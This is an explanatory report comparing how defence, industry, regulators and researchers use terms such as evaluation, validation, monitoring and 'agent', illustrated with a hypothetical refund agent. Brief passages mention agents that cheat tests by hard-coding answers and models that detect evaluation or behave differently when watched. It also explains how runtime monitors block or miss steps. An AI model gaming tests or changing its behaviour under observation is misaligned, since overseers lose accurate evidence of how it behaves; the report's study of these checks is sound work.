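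Security specialists also disagree about how red teaming relates to audit. Feffer and colleagues quote Wood and Duggan as saying that red teaming "is not an audit". The concern is that people who think they are being audited may reveal less about their system's weaknesses. The shop's staff might tell a colleague on the red team how to get round the payment filter, but hesitate to tell an examiner whose report goes to the bank.

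Feffer and colleagues responded to the disagreement with a list of questions for organisers to answer. These include which version of the model the team attacked, what kind of attacker it imitated, how much time and access it had, and who will see the report. A bank that received the shop's answers could judge the exercise without first deciding whether it counted as red teaming.

### Test and evaluation in defence

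Armed forces usually say "test and evaluation" (T&E) as one phrase, but the two words refer to different steps. According to Richard and colleagues, testing means generating data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. A separate authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to put the system into service (the "determination to field"). That authority also weighs operational need, cost and schedule.

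Suppose the refund agent handles 291 of the release suite's 300 requests correctly, or 97 per cent. In defence terms, that count is a test result. If the shop requires 98 per cent, the evaluation is the judgement that the agent falls short. The owner might still decide to launch it, with staff approving every refund. Anthropic's guide defines an evaluation as a test, so an AI developer who followed it would call the run itself the evaluation and might have no separate name for the judgement or the launch decision.

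Deciding whether to field a system is a separate step from testing and evaluating it. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". It could keep its promises on testing and evaluation and still field agents that did badly.

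To identify the assumptions behind T&E methods, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen experts. The documents yielded 240 testing and evaluation practices, ranging from checks on single components to monitoring after deployment. The researchers identified eight assumptions about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all of them. The examples in the table apply each assumption to the shop.

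| Assumption behind established methods | How the refund agent could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two $50 refunds look alike, but one goes to the buyer and one to an impostor |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent opens a courier's web page that no tester has seen |
| The set of connected tools and services stays fixed | The shop connects the agent to its loyalty scheme after launch |
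| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Notes that the agent saves in one trial affect the next |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory fills with old disputes while its version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent starts to favour customer satisfaction over the refund policy |
| Results for a component remain a good guide once it is part of a larger system | A fraud-checking agent that passed alone misreads the refund agent's summaries |
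| A human operator can keep control | A supervisor has to approve hundreds of refunds an hour and stops reading them |

One of the report's military scenarios shows how test evidence can go out of date without anyone noticing. An agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group, and the officers on each watch inherit it from the last. The agent passes on its own inferences together with the sensor reports, without marking which is which. The information it has stored since testing affects its later behaviour. Because nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts new tests, and the records no longer match how the agent behaves.

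In such a case the test results can be accurate and still fail to support a claim about the system in service. Richard and colleagues place the weakness in the assurance case's argument, which explains why the test evidence applies to the claim. They think narrower claims remain possible if methods improve, such as that an agent is trustworthy in one limited role, or that a checker compares every high-consequence action with a rule before the action takes effect. The shop's payment filter could support the second kind of claim.

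Most of the weakening was inferred by comparing the properties of agents with descriptions of test methods, without experiments, and most of the literature used predates the deployment of agents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Several of the assumptions were also doubtful for ordinary software, whose operators have long added services after launch and approved warnings without reading them. The argument is strongest on memory and on the agent's choice of its own inputs, because those features let a system's behaviour change without anyone altering the system.

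### What practitioners call evaluation

Commercial software teams seem to use the words more loosely. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, about how their organisations establish trust in generative AI, both as a tool for writing software and as part of their products. Three research teams, based in Sweden, Italy and the United States, chose the interviewees from industries including telecommunications, defence, banking and government. The paper reports that evaluation was the way of gaining assurance that interviewees named most often, "across the Kazman set of interviews in particular". That set contains the US-based team's nine interviews. The paper does not give the number of people who named evaluation or any other method.

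The people who named evaluation did not all mean the same thing by it. One called it the core mechanism for trustworthy AI, and included checks for agents that cheat by hard-coding the answers to a test. Another considered it essential but said that benchmark contamination undermined it, because a model may have seen the questions during training. The second was evidently thinking of benchmarks, while the first wanted to catch agents that get a perfect score by cheating. In a third organisation, evaluation took the form of "quality gates" and "validation agents", which check the output of other AI systems.

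"Validation" was used just as loosely. Several practitioners meant the routine work of checking AI output, often by hand, and the paper describes a "validation burden" that is growing faster than people's capacity to review. In that sense, the shop's staff would validate a refund each time they approved one. An automotive software architect, whose systems have a target of one failure in 100 million hours, talked instead about assurance cases and "forward-looking verification plans" for gathering evidence over four or five software releases.

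Safety engineers seemed to say "verification" where commercial developers said "evaluation", but this difference could come from the interviewers as easily as from the industries. The US-based team interviewed seven of the eight people from enterprise software services and nobody from the safety-critical group, and the teams applied their shared set of questions in slightly different ways.

All three teams also used language models to help summarise the interviews. The paper acknowledges the risk of "paraphrasing drift" and treats the transcripts as the authoritative record. Drift may be a small problem for a study of trust, but it matters more for a study of vocabulary, because a summary that replaces "testing" with "evaluation" changes which term the practitioner appears to have used. The passage on evaluation is mostly paraphrase, with a few of the practitioners' own words.

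The study is therefore good evidence that experienced people use "evaluation" for different activities, but weak evidence of how common each use is, because the authors chose participants for variety and the shared definition they report is of trustworthiness, not evaluation. They have well over 400 pages of transcripts, in which someone could count how often each term appears and record which activity the speaker meant by it.

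## What does "monitoring" mean, and when does it become evaluation?

Most of the evaluations described so far take place before an agent goes into service. People tend to call later checks "monitoring", but the word covers work that differs in who does it, how fast it produces a result and whether it can prevent harm. If the refund shop tells its bank that it monitors the agent, the shop could mean any of four activities.

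| Activity | Who does it | On what data | How fast | What follows from a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | A program that engineers have installed | The step the agent is about to take, and the run so far | Before the step takes effect | The program blocks the step or asks a person |
| Operational tracking | The engineers who run the service | Logs, error rates, costs, scores on samples | Minutes to weeks | Engineers repair the agent or restore an earlier version |
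| Post-market monitoring | The company that provides the system | Experience of its use, including customers' data | Throughout the system's life | Corrective action, and a report to the authorities if the incident is serious |
| Study of effects | Researchers inside or outside the company | Outcomes for the people affected, often with a comparison group | Weeks to months | A redesign, a change of policy or a publication |

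### Stopping a step before it takes effect

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, defines a runtime monitor as a simple machine that reads events one at a time:

M = ⟨Q, q⁰, Σ, V, δ, λ⟩

Q is the set of states the monitor can be in, q⁰ is its starting state, Σ is the set of observations it can receive, and V is the set of verdicts it can output. When an observation σ arrives, the monitor moves from its current state q to a new state q′ = δ(q, σ). It then outputs the verdict λ(q′), or no verdict if the observations so far are not enough to decide.

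Suppose the shop's $100 limit applies to the total refunded on each order. The monitor's state is that running total. If the agent refunds $60 and later requests another $70, the second refund would bring the total to $130, so the monitor's verdict is "reject".

Under this definition, the monitor's verdict stops the payment only if the payment system holds the request until the monitor returns it. Ferrando calls a held request a decision event, and an event that only reports what the agent is doing an observation event. The same monitor could give the same verdict on the $70 refund by reading yesterday's log, but the refund would already have been paid.

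The monitor also has to correct its total after it blocks a request. If the total stays at $130 after the $70 payment is blocked, the monitor will reject a later request for $30, although that payment would bring the real total to only $90. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. The shop's audit log should keep the $70 attempt, but the monitor should start from $60 when it decides on the next payment.

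Ferrando also proves that a monitor can guarantee prevention if four conditions hold. In the shop example, every payment must pass through the checkpoint, the checkpoint must handle payments one at a time, it must reject every payment that would break the rule, and a rejection or a fault in the monitor must always block the payment. The proof is by induction. The record starts with no violations, and no released payment can add one. A second route to the payment system would break the first condition. The guarantee also depends on what the monitor can detect, so it doesn't solve the shop's problem with impostors.

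Other papers describe similar mechanisms in different words. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor runs an "intercept-evaluate-commit cycle". It suspends each tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and allows the call only if the policy permits that state. Here evaluation is one step of monitoring, and the title calls the whole approach verification.

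*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) puts its runtime monitor under the heading "Runtime Verification". The monitor reads a log of the agent's actions and, when it finds a violation, can pause the agent, undo the action or alert a person. Because it works from a log, it probably could not prevent an improper refund, but it could limit the damage.

### Tracking a live service

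*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) traces operational tracking to DevOps, a way of working in ordinary software engineering that combines development with operations and automates much of the checking. Software teams were settling on DevOps by 2008. MLOps later applied the idea to machine-learning systems, and companies now promote "LLMOps" for language models and "AgentOps" for agents.

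The shop's engineers might have a screen that shows response times, failed tool calls, the cost of each request and the share of requests the agent passes to staff. They would watch for drift, a gradual change in the agent's inputs or performance. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of drift in the data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers don't, as when more customers write about unwanted gifts in January. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, as when the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60.

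The screen would probably show the January messages. It might show nothing unusual after the policy change, because an agent that kept refusing returns on day 31 would produce the same figures as before. To notice the fault, somebody would need to know the correct answer to each request, and Rao and colleagues report that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable in live use.

People still have to interpret a signal, even when it is clear. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes a four-month development pilot of a tool called AgentEval. Eight of its alerts were genuine regressions (things that had worked before a change and no longer did), 12 were borderline and three were false. Developers made 14 changes because of its findings. Although the tool is named for evaluation, the survey discusses it under maintenance,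 alongside operational monitoring.

Engineers who track a service normally act on the next version or the next day's traffic, while a runtime monitor acts on the current step. Mirto and colleagues therefore put runtime monitors and drift management in separate categories.

### Monitoring after sale in EU law

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as the recruitment agent discussed earlier, to carry out post-market monitoring. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means everything providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

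The company that provides the recruitment agent must collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, although employers who use the agent may supply the data. The provider must follow a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, it should also examine how the agent interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. For example, if the employer's own scheduling agent misread the recruitment agent's rankings, a review of the recruitment agent alone could miss the problem.

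Serious incidents must also be reported to the national authority within 15 days in most cases, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is widespread or severe, according to a summary by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The authority's own checks on products and companies have a different name, market surveillance.

The Act uses "evaluation" for work done both before and after a system goes on the market. It defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" before that point. Under Article 72, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, monitoring data must also allow the provider to "evaluate" whether the system continues to comply. Evaluation in that article is the judgement the provider makes from the evidence that monitoring supplies. Defence testers similarly separate a test result from the decision about whether it is good enough.

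Sources differ on when the monitoring duty starts to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the 2026 amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, treats the monitoring duty as already applying to some of those products.

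### Studying effects in use

To find out how the agent affects customers, the shop could send a random half of its complaints to the agent and the rest to its staff, then compare how many customers in each group buy something again within three months. Rao and colleagues count such field studies as a monitoring method, although many researchers would call this one an evaluation or a trial.

Researchers can also study a monitor in this way. Ge and colleagues describe Wink, a system that detects an agent's misbehaviour and adds corrective guidance to its trajectory. Its developers compared two versions in live use for 15 days (an A/B test). To decide whether the agent had recovered, they had a language model read the 15 steps after each intervention. Ge and colleagues point out that this measures recovery over those steps, and that success on the whole task would need a separate measurement.

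A participant in one of the workshops Rao and colleagues describe complained that an organisation can take months to approve such a study, even one exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. By then, the agent may have a new model and new tools.

### The NIST report on monitoring

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, in March 2026. The report draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a literature review. Rao and colleagues thank experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. The appendix gives a total of more than 250 participants, but the attendance figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

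The review team started with five papers that the center's specialists had recommended, expanded the set to 23 and drafted a list of monitoring categories. They also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked each to propose categories, suggesting that about six would be enough. Participants at the largest workshop devised their own categories before they saw the draft, then commented on it. Two reviewers sorted all the workshop statements by theme, and the review grew to 87 papers as participants suggested sources and the team followed citations. The final list has six categories, and the prompt to the language models may have influenced that number. The report doesn't say how often the two reviewers agreed.

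| Category | Question in the report | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of refunds that follow the policy |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | How often the payment system times out |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
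| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to pose as an account holder |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the logs hold personal data for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose refunds they are owed |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the published papers did, and security less. Both gave less attention to operational and compliance monitoring. Rao and colleagues suggest that the difference on human factors may be a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

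*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, offers the categories as a "common language" for parts of the field. A company could use them to check whether it had forgotten a subject, such as compliance. But they sort monitoring by what people look at, not by what they do, so they don't separate the four activities. For example, "security monitoring" of the refund agent could mean the payment filter, a weekly chart of suspicious requests or a six-month study of fraud.

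### Any type of measurement

The report defines monitoring as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, and gives tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering as examples. It covers only the period after a system is at least partly in operation. Under these definitions, an evaluation becomes monitoring when the system goes live. If the shop ran its 300 scripted requests on Monday and launched the agent that night, running the same requests on Tuesday would be monitoring.

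A broad definition suits a survey meant to cover every kind of check, but it is less useful in a contract because it omits two distinctions that matter to the bank. The first is between measuring a payment and blocking it, since the definition mentions only measurement. The second is between scripted requests and real ones. The report notes that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may then behave differently, so Tuesday's scripted run would be open to the same doubt as Monday's. Records of real customers would be less open to it, though the report also cites concerns that an AI system could change its behaviour in response to being watched.

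It is also unclear how far monitoring extends beyond the AI system itself. Rao and colleagues limit their report to an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, excluding societal indicators and economic trends. Yet their sixth category covers whether the system promotes human flourishing, which would be hard to determine without some such indicators.

### Five groups of open questions

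Workshop participants and the papers raised many questions that Rao and colleagues sorted under who, what, when, why and how.

On who should monitor, participants asked who is responsible for fixing a problem once it is found, how to avoid leaving the work to users, and how outsiders could test a system continuously when third-party evaluations are often single events. Questions about what to monitor include whether existing measurements are good enough and when an AI feature is too small a part of a commercial product to need monitoring. On timing, one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked how often to re-evaluate a system, and the question of when to stop came from a paper in the review.

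The "why" questions concern monitoring's role in managing risk, and include "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" The questions about how to monitor cover which methods still work after deployment and how to divide the work between programs and people.

These are examples, and the report doesn't include a count of how many people raised each one. The workshop quotations come from notes, because nobody recorded the sessions. Still, the question about audits came from people NIST had invited for their expertise or members of its AI consortium. The shop's outside examiner and its engineers could read the same logs, but only the examiner has to compare them with stated criteria.

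### The same overlap in research papers

A paper with "monitoring" in its title may not involve observing a live system. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) presents a "monitoring and triage methodology" but explains it under the heading "Triangulated Evaluation Methodology". The paper calls the programs that check an agent's quality, suitability and efficiency "evaluators" when describing the set-up and "monitors" when reporting the results. These programs read the records after each run, so they can't stop the agent from taking a step.

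Boston and colleagues put one error into each of 100 sets of invented accounting documents and ran the agent on clean and altered versions, for 220 runs in total. Their monitors could not tell the two versions apart because the agent treated every document as an invoice, and the many faults this caused hid the planted errors. The result is a reason to check that an agent's basic connections work before looking for subtle mistakes.

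The other main result, a 43-fold reduction in the findings people would have to read, is weaker. The monitors produced 10,453 findings and sent 243 to human reviewers, but 220 of those came from hidden files that the test software had wrongly counted as documents. The researchers had also set each monitor's severity level in advance, so the reduction partly reflects their own settings. By NIST's definition, the experiment was a pre-deployment evaluation because it used no system in service.

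Ge and colleagues draw the boundary elsewhere. Their survey places runtime assurance, which monitors a deployed run for violations of specified properties and triggers a response, under testing and assurance. It places operational monitoring, which records events so that maintainers can understand them, under maintenance. This resembles the distinction between a runtime monitor and operational tracking, but the survey's placement of individual systems doesn't always follow it. PolicyGuard, which intercepts actions that may break a policy, appears under implementation. ADR, which blocks some disclosures of passwords and other credentials before they reach the model, appears under maintenance. The survey discusses the trust scores of a system called A-Trust under assurance, and the controls that use those scores under maintenance.

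The survey classifies each contribution by the engineering problem it addresses, and one paper can address several. A reader who wants every mechanism that can stop an agent's step therefore has to look in three chapters.

Flehmig and colleagues (2025) propose "reliability monitoring". A detector flags inputs unlike those the agent learned from, and a second layer shows a human operator what the agent is doing internally. The operator needs both because the agent may either fail on an unfamiliar input or adapt to it successfully. If the operator judges the agent unreliable, a fallback takes over. The proposal is conceptual and assumes a secure environment and infrastructure that never fails.

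They cite the AI Act's duty of post-market monitoring as support for such a system, but the connection is loose. In one of their examples, an alert helps an operator intervene during a hydrogen transfer. Post-market monitoring is a provider's review of experience across all its customers, and the alerts could supply data for it. The Act's separate requirement for human oversight is closer to what they propose.

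### One nightly check with two names

Suppose the refund agent now handles 500 refunds a day. Every night, a grading model reads a random sample of 50 of the day's trajectories and scores each one against the refund policy. This is monitoring by NIST's definition, because it measures a deployed system. It is also evaluation, because it scores the agent against a policy. Ferrando would call the grading model an offline monitor, because it reviews the refunds too late to prevent them.

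Suppose also that a courier changes its website and each refund afterwards has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the policy, which means about ten improper refunds a day. If the grader recognises every improper refund it reads, the chance that it finds at least one in a night's sample is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Over three nights the chance is about 95 per cent, but by then the shop will have issued around 30 improper refunds.

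If the data team treats the check as an evaluation, it may add up a month's marks and report that 98 per cent of refunds followed the policy. The agent passes because the shop required that percentage before launch. If the engineers treat the same check as monitoring, someone should receive the first failed trajectory the next morning and can then find the courier's new page and stop refunds that depend on it.

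The name of a check doesn't settle who reads the marks, how soon, or whether that person may switch the agent off, so the shop has to decide. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU couldn't avoid its monitoring duty by calling the check an evaluation, because the Act's definition of monitoring covers all activities that serve the stated purpose. A bank that wants to stop improper refunds before they go out should ask for a payment filter, since even a perfect nightly check would let the first day's improper refunds through.

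## Why has no common vocabulary formed?

The shop and its bank could settle what "monitoring" means by defining it in their contract, but the wider field has not settled it. There are four plausible reasons: established professions brought their own words, laws fix the meaning of some terms, companies can profit from vague labels, and people still disagree about what an agent is. Most of the evidence for these reasons is indirect, because it is easier to show that people use words differently than to show why.

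### Established fields bring their own words

If this explanation is right, people should prefer terms that their industry used before AI arrived, and newer terms should spread slowly. The closest thing to a test is a UK study from June 2024, *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024). Houghton and King surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in seven industries and interviewed 30 people in human resources, finance, and the connected and autonomous vehicle industry. They did the study at DG Cities, a consultancy, partly to find out whether firms wanted a tool for translating between terms. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published it that November as an annex to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*.

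Respondents chose the term they preferred for the processes that ensure that AI works and that people use it as intended. The table gives the six main options.

| Preferred term | All firms | Small and medium-sized firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | 30% | 24% | 34% |
| AI quality assurance | 20% | 23% | 18% |
| AI risk management | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| AI assurance | 10% | 11% | 9% |
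| Tools for trustworthy AI | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| AI quality infrastructure | 6% | 5% | 6% |

"AI assurance", the government's own term, came fourth, but it and "quality assurance" together drew as many people as "AI governance". "Quality assurance" is an old phrase in manufacturing and software, so its lead over "AI assurance" fits the explanation.

The differences between industries also fit this explanation. When asked which terms they used, 21 per cent of respondents in manufacturing named "AI assurance", against 10 per cent in financial services. If the seven industries had about 190 respondents each, that gap would be roughly three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely cause. In financial services, 30 per cent named "AI risk management", against 19 per cent in retail and 16 per cent in media, marketing and public relations. In media, marketing and public relations, 44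 per cent did not know, compared with a third of all respondents.

In the interviews, one banker said that "AI risk management" felt "hugely right to us as a bank", because managing AI risks was a small part of managing risk in general. They found "AI assurance" unclear and "too woolly", and objected that it doesn't mention risk. Several people in finance preferred "responsible AI" to "trustworthy AI", and recalled their industry's move to "responsible banking" after the 2008 crash. Among respondents in medicine and health sciences, 38 per cent chose "ethical AI", compared with an average of 20 per cent. Medicine's long tradition of professional ethics may explain this, but Houghton and King don't test that idea.

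Older business terms were also far better known. Almost everyone had heard of risk assessment (98 per cent), performance testing and compliance audit (both 94 per cent). Fewer knew bias audit (62 per cent) or conformity assessment (61 per cent), and only 35 per cent knew red teaming. The high figures may overstate what people know about AI, because a manager can know compliance audits from health and safety inspections without having seen one applied to software.

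Half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" differ in meaning, but they explained the difference in different ways. One described an audit as a test by a third party, and said testing and assessment are done internally. Another said testing happens before release, and audit and assessment happen afterwards. The refund shop's employees review the logs of a live system each week, which would not count as an audit under the first explanation but could under the second.

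The survey is good evidence that industries prefer different terms, but weaker evidence that older vocabularies caused the differences, because only the interviews touch on reasons. Different terms also don't necessarily have different meanings. A bank that does "risk management" might run the same tests as a car maker that does "assurance". Not everyone was convinced that words were the main problem. A developer of autonomous vehicles asked instead what firms were supposed to be assuring and how much evidence would be enough.

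The figures are more than two years old, and the people surveyed were managers, not specialists in testing agents. The trade association techUK (2025) has since examined AI assurance sector by sector, but it did not survey terminology.

Banking provides firmer evidence of what the terms mean. In April 2026, US regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It divides "validation" into three components: assessing whether a model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring whether it still performs as expected. Bank staff do this work, and internal auditors then judge whether it is rigorous, generally without repeating it.

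A bank employee who learns that the refund agent "was validated" could therefore expect someone to still be watching it, which the machine-learning sense of the word doesn't imply. Banks have built job titles, procedures and records around their own meaning, so changing it would be expensive. That seems a likely reason for keeping the old words, but neither the guidance nor the UK study estimates the cost.

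### Laws fix their own terms

Regulators can't freely adopt another field's usage, because a legal definition binds everyone who applies the law. An official enforcing the EU AI Act must use "conformity assessment" and "post-market monitoring" as the Act defines them, even if accountants or engineers use similar words differently.

New technology has to fit older definitions. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven accounts of agentic AI, mostly from public bodies, with documents from six AI developers. They found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of the term. The EU AI Act, for example, covers agents only as "AI systems". Osmond and Jego attribute part of the delay to later frameworks reusing definitions that the OECD, NIST and the EU wrote when most AI systems took an input and returned a prediction or a classification.

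But lawmakers can also spread a shared definition. The EU's drafters followed the OECD's text, so both describe an AI system in close to the same words, as a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Once a definition is in law, though, changing a word requires new legislation.

Governments can also add new names. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates US national banks, has written a framework for its examiners about "Super Intelligence" (SI). Citing an executive order published in October 2026, the OCC explains in a footnote that the phrase refers to the technologies that federal law had called "artificial intelligence", together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". A bank's compliance staff might reasonably commit the jangle fallacy by taking "AI" and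 "SI" for different technologies.

The OCC framework also places performance monitoring under "oversight", testing under "assurance" and model risk management under "control". In an April document, the OCC and the Federal Reserve had treated monitoring as part of validation. The new groupings are headings, not legal definitions, and some activities appear under two of them. A bank that organised its records by one document would still have to rearrange them to match the other.

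The legal explanation is well supported for particular terms, because anyone can read the definitions, but it explains much less about the field as a whole. Most of the official descriptions of agentic AI that Osmond and Jego collected are non-binding guidance, so their writers could have agreed on a definition, but they did not. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, while New Zealand's business ministry requires only one. No statute obliges an AI company to use "evaluation" or "red teaming" in a particular way in a blog post.

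### Sellers gain from broad labels

Companies might also have reasons to keep a word vague. Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen make this case in *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. They collected definitions of AI agents from leading firms and compared them on seven features. For each feature, the table shows a version of the refund agent that would lack it.

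| Feature | A version of the refund agent without it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Staff direct every step |
| A large language model | A program issues refunds by fixed rules |
| Learning or feedback | The agent repeats a mistake after staff correct it |
| Memory | Each conversation starts with no record of earlier ones |
| Planning or reasoning | The agent always follows the same sequence of steps |
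| Collaboration | The agent works without other programs or staff |
| Perception | The agent cannot take in new information, such as a courier's tracking page |

Autonomy was the only feature common to all the companies' definitions, and they disagreed about what it involves. IBM and Amazon Web Services describe a range of agents, from simple ones that react according to strict rules to ones that update their own behaviour. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but the consultancy McKinsey says that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot or asked a model for a sonnet has probably encountered "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

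Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, found similar differences. Anthropic's definition requires language models to direct their own processes and use of tools. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide which step an application takes next. An email sorter in which a model chooses between two folders would seem to meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's.

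The CSIS brief argues that vendors can exploit the ambiguity by calling basic automation an "agent" to make a modest tool sound transformational, or by calling a powerful system an "assistant" to avoid scrutiny. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what the system must do may receive almost anything. If the refund shop invited bids for "agentic refund handling", one supplier could offer a chatbot that explains the returns policy and another could offer software with access to the payment system. Both bids would match the wording of the request, but the shop couldn't sensibly compare their prices.

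Testing would have the same problem. The shop could score the chatbot by checking its answers against the policy, but it would have to test the payment software for improper refunds, misuse by customers and failures of the connected services. No standard set of tests for "agents" could suit both. Atalan, Reynolds and Jensen add that buyers may spend too much on testing the model and too little on finding out how the system changes the work of the people around it.

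The brief's comparison of definitions is evidence that companies disagree. The rest of the brief is argument, because it doesn't measure any harm. It gives no example of a contract in which a supplier met the wording but delivered the wrong system, or of a test that went wrong because of a label. It also doesn't show that companies chose their definitions for commercial advantage. A company that sells tools for connecting language models to databases will probably define agents by the tools they use, because those are the agents it knows.

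There is some evidence of promotional language. Osmond and Jego quote the Bank of Singapore's description of its agentic system as pursuing goals with "intelligent initiative". The system, which drafts reports on where clients' wealth came from, starts when a relationship manager uploads the documents. However, the bank was publicising its own use of the tool, not selling it.

Sellers may also benefit from the choice of words for checking. A firm that reads a client's documents for two days may charge more if it calls the work an "audit", and a developer may prefer "independent evaluation" to "a test we commissioned". This is plausible but not established, since the brief examined definitions of agents, not of audits or evaluations. A broad label such as "agent" may attract buyers, but it can also hurt the seller by bringing more demanding tests.

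### Researchers and officials still disagree about what an agent is

The disagreement over what "agent" means is much older than language models. Bent traces it to the 1990s, when researchers in several branches of AI adopted the word. In 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that it might become a "noise term", and according to a 1999 textbook, no universally accepted definition existed. As a recent example, Bent cites two papers from one AI conference. The agents in one are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learn by trial and error to play games such as hide and seek.

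The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) looks for common ground by comparing existing definitions of AI agents with the OECD's definition of an AI system. It covers 18 sources, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. All 18 mention objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Many, but not all, mention influence on the environment and the ability to adapt, and only four mention data and input.

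The OECD distinguishes "AI agent" from "agentic AI", which many people treat as synonyms. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods. By these definitions, the refund agent is an AI agent but not agentic AI, although it fits the definition of an agentic system in Mirto and colleagues' review. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency falls between these two positions, because it refers to a layer of software that coordinates "one or more agents".

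Osmond and Jego consider it a plain mistake to require several agents. In their view, a system is agentic if a program runs a model in a loop with access to tools. The program reads the model's text as an instruction to a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition. One model in such a loop, with permission to change a live database, can do more damage than several models that only exchange messages.

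They find three other recurring errors in official definitions:

- Officials describe software in human terms, such as "reasoning" and making "judgment calls".
- They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, when the move from a single reply to a loop is a change of structure.
- They write that agents "learn" and "remember", when the underlying model usually stays fixed and the program adds stored text to its input.

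The point about the loop is useful because it draws attention to permissions and tools, which an examiner can inspect. But Osmond and Jego judge the official definitions against documents from six companies, using the elements those companies most clearly agree on. This leaves out the disagreements CSIS found among several of the same companies. Four of the eleven entries, including the EU Act, have no specific definition of agentic AI, which is more an omission than a mistake.

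Their own proposed definition repeats some of the faults. It describes a system in human terms, as one that perceives context and plans, and says the system needs "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. They also blame the errors on a lack of engineers among the drafters, but don't document who the drafters were. The OECD's report fits that explanation poorly. Its contributors included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi, according to PPC Land, yet it still associates agentic AI with several agents.

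A third view is that nobody should force agreement. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop that the Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley held in October 2025, partly to establish shared definitions. Tabassi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that treating agency as a spectrum is more useful than insisting on one definition. They would describe a system by its autonomy, capacity to learn and pursuit of goals, then ask what it can do and how it can fail. They worry that a definition based on today's systems would tie evaluation methods to an outdated model of the technology.

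This view and Osmond and Jego's objection to degrees of autonomy are partly about different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A program either runs a model in a loop or it doesn't, but how much the loop may do without permission varies. The OECD report, as PPC Land describes it, distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, the refund agent would only recommend a refund, and an employee would have to make the payment. At the second, it would pay once an employee approved. At the third, it would pay unless an employee stopped it, and at the highest, it would pay without any human involvement. The shop's agent works at the highest level for refunds up to $100 but has to pass larger ones to staff, so one agent can work at two levels.

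Bent combines both approaches. To count as an agent, a system must meet three minimum conditions: it must measurably affect its environment, pursue goals over several steps, and keep a record of the environment between interactions. Bent would then rate qualifying systems on five dimensions, including autonomy and learning. A chatbot that only answers questions would fail the first condition. The third condition might exclude a refund agent that started every conversation afresh, even if it could pay out money.

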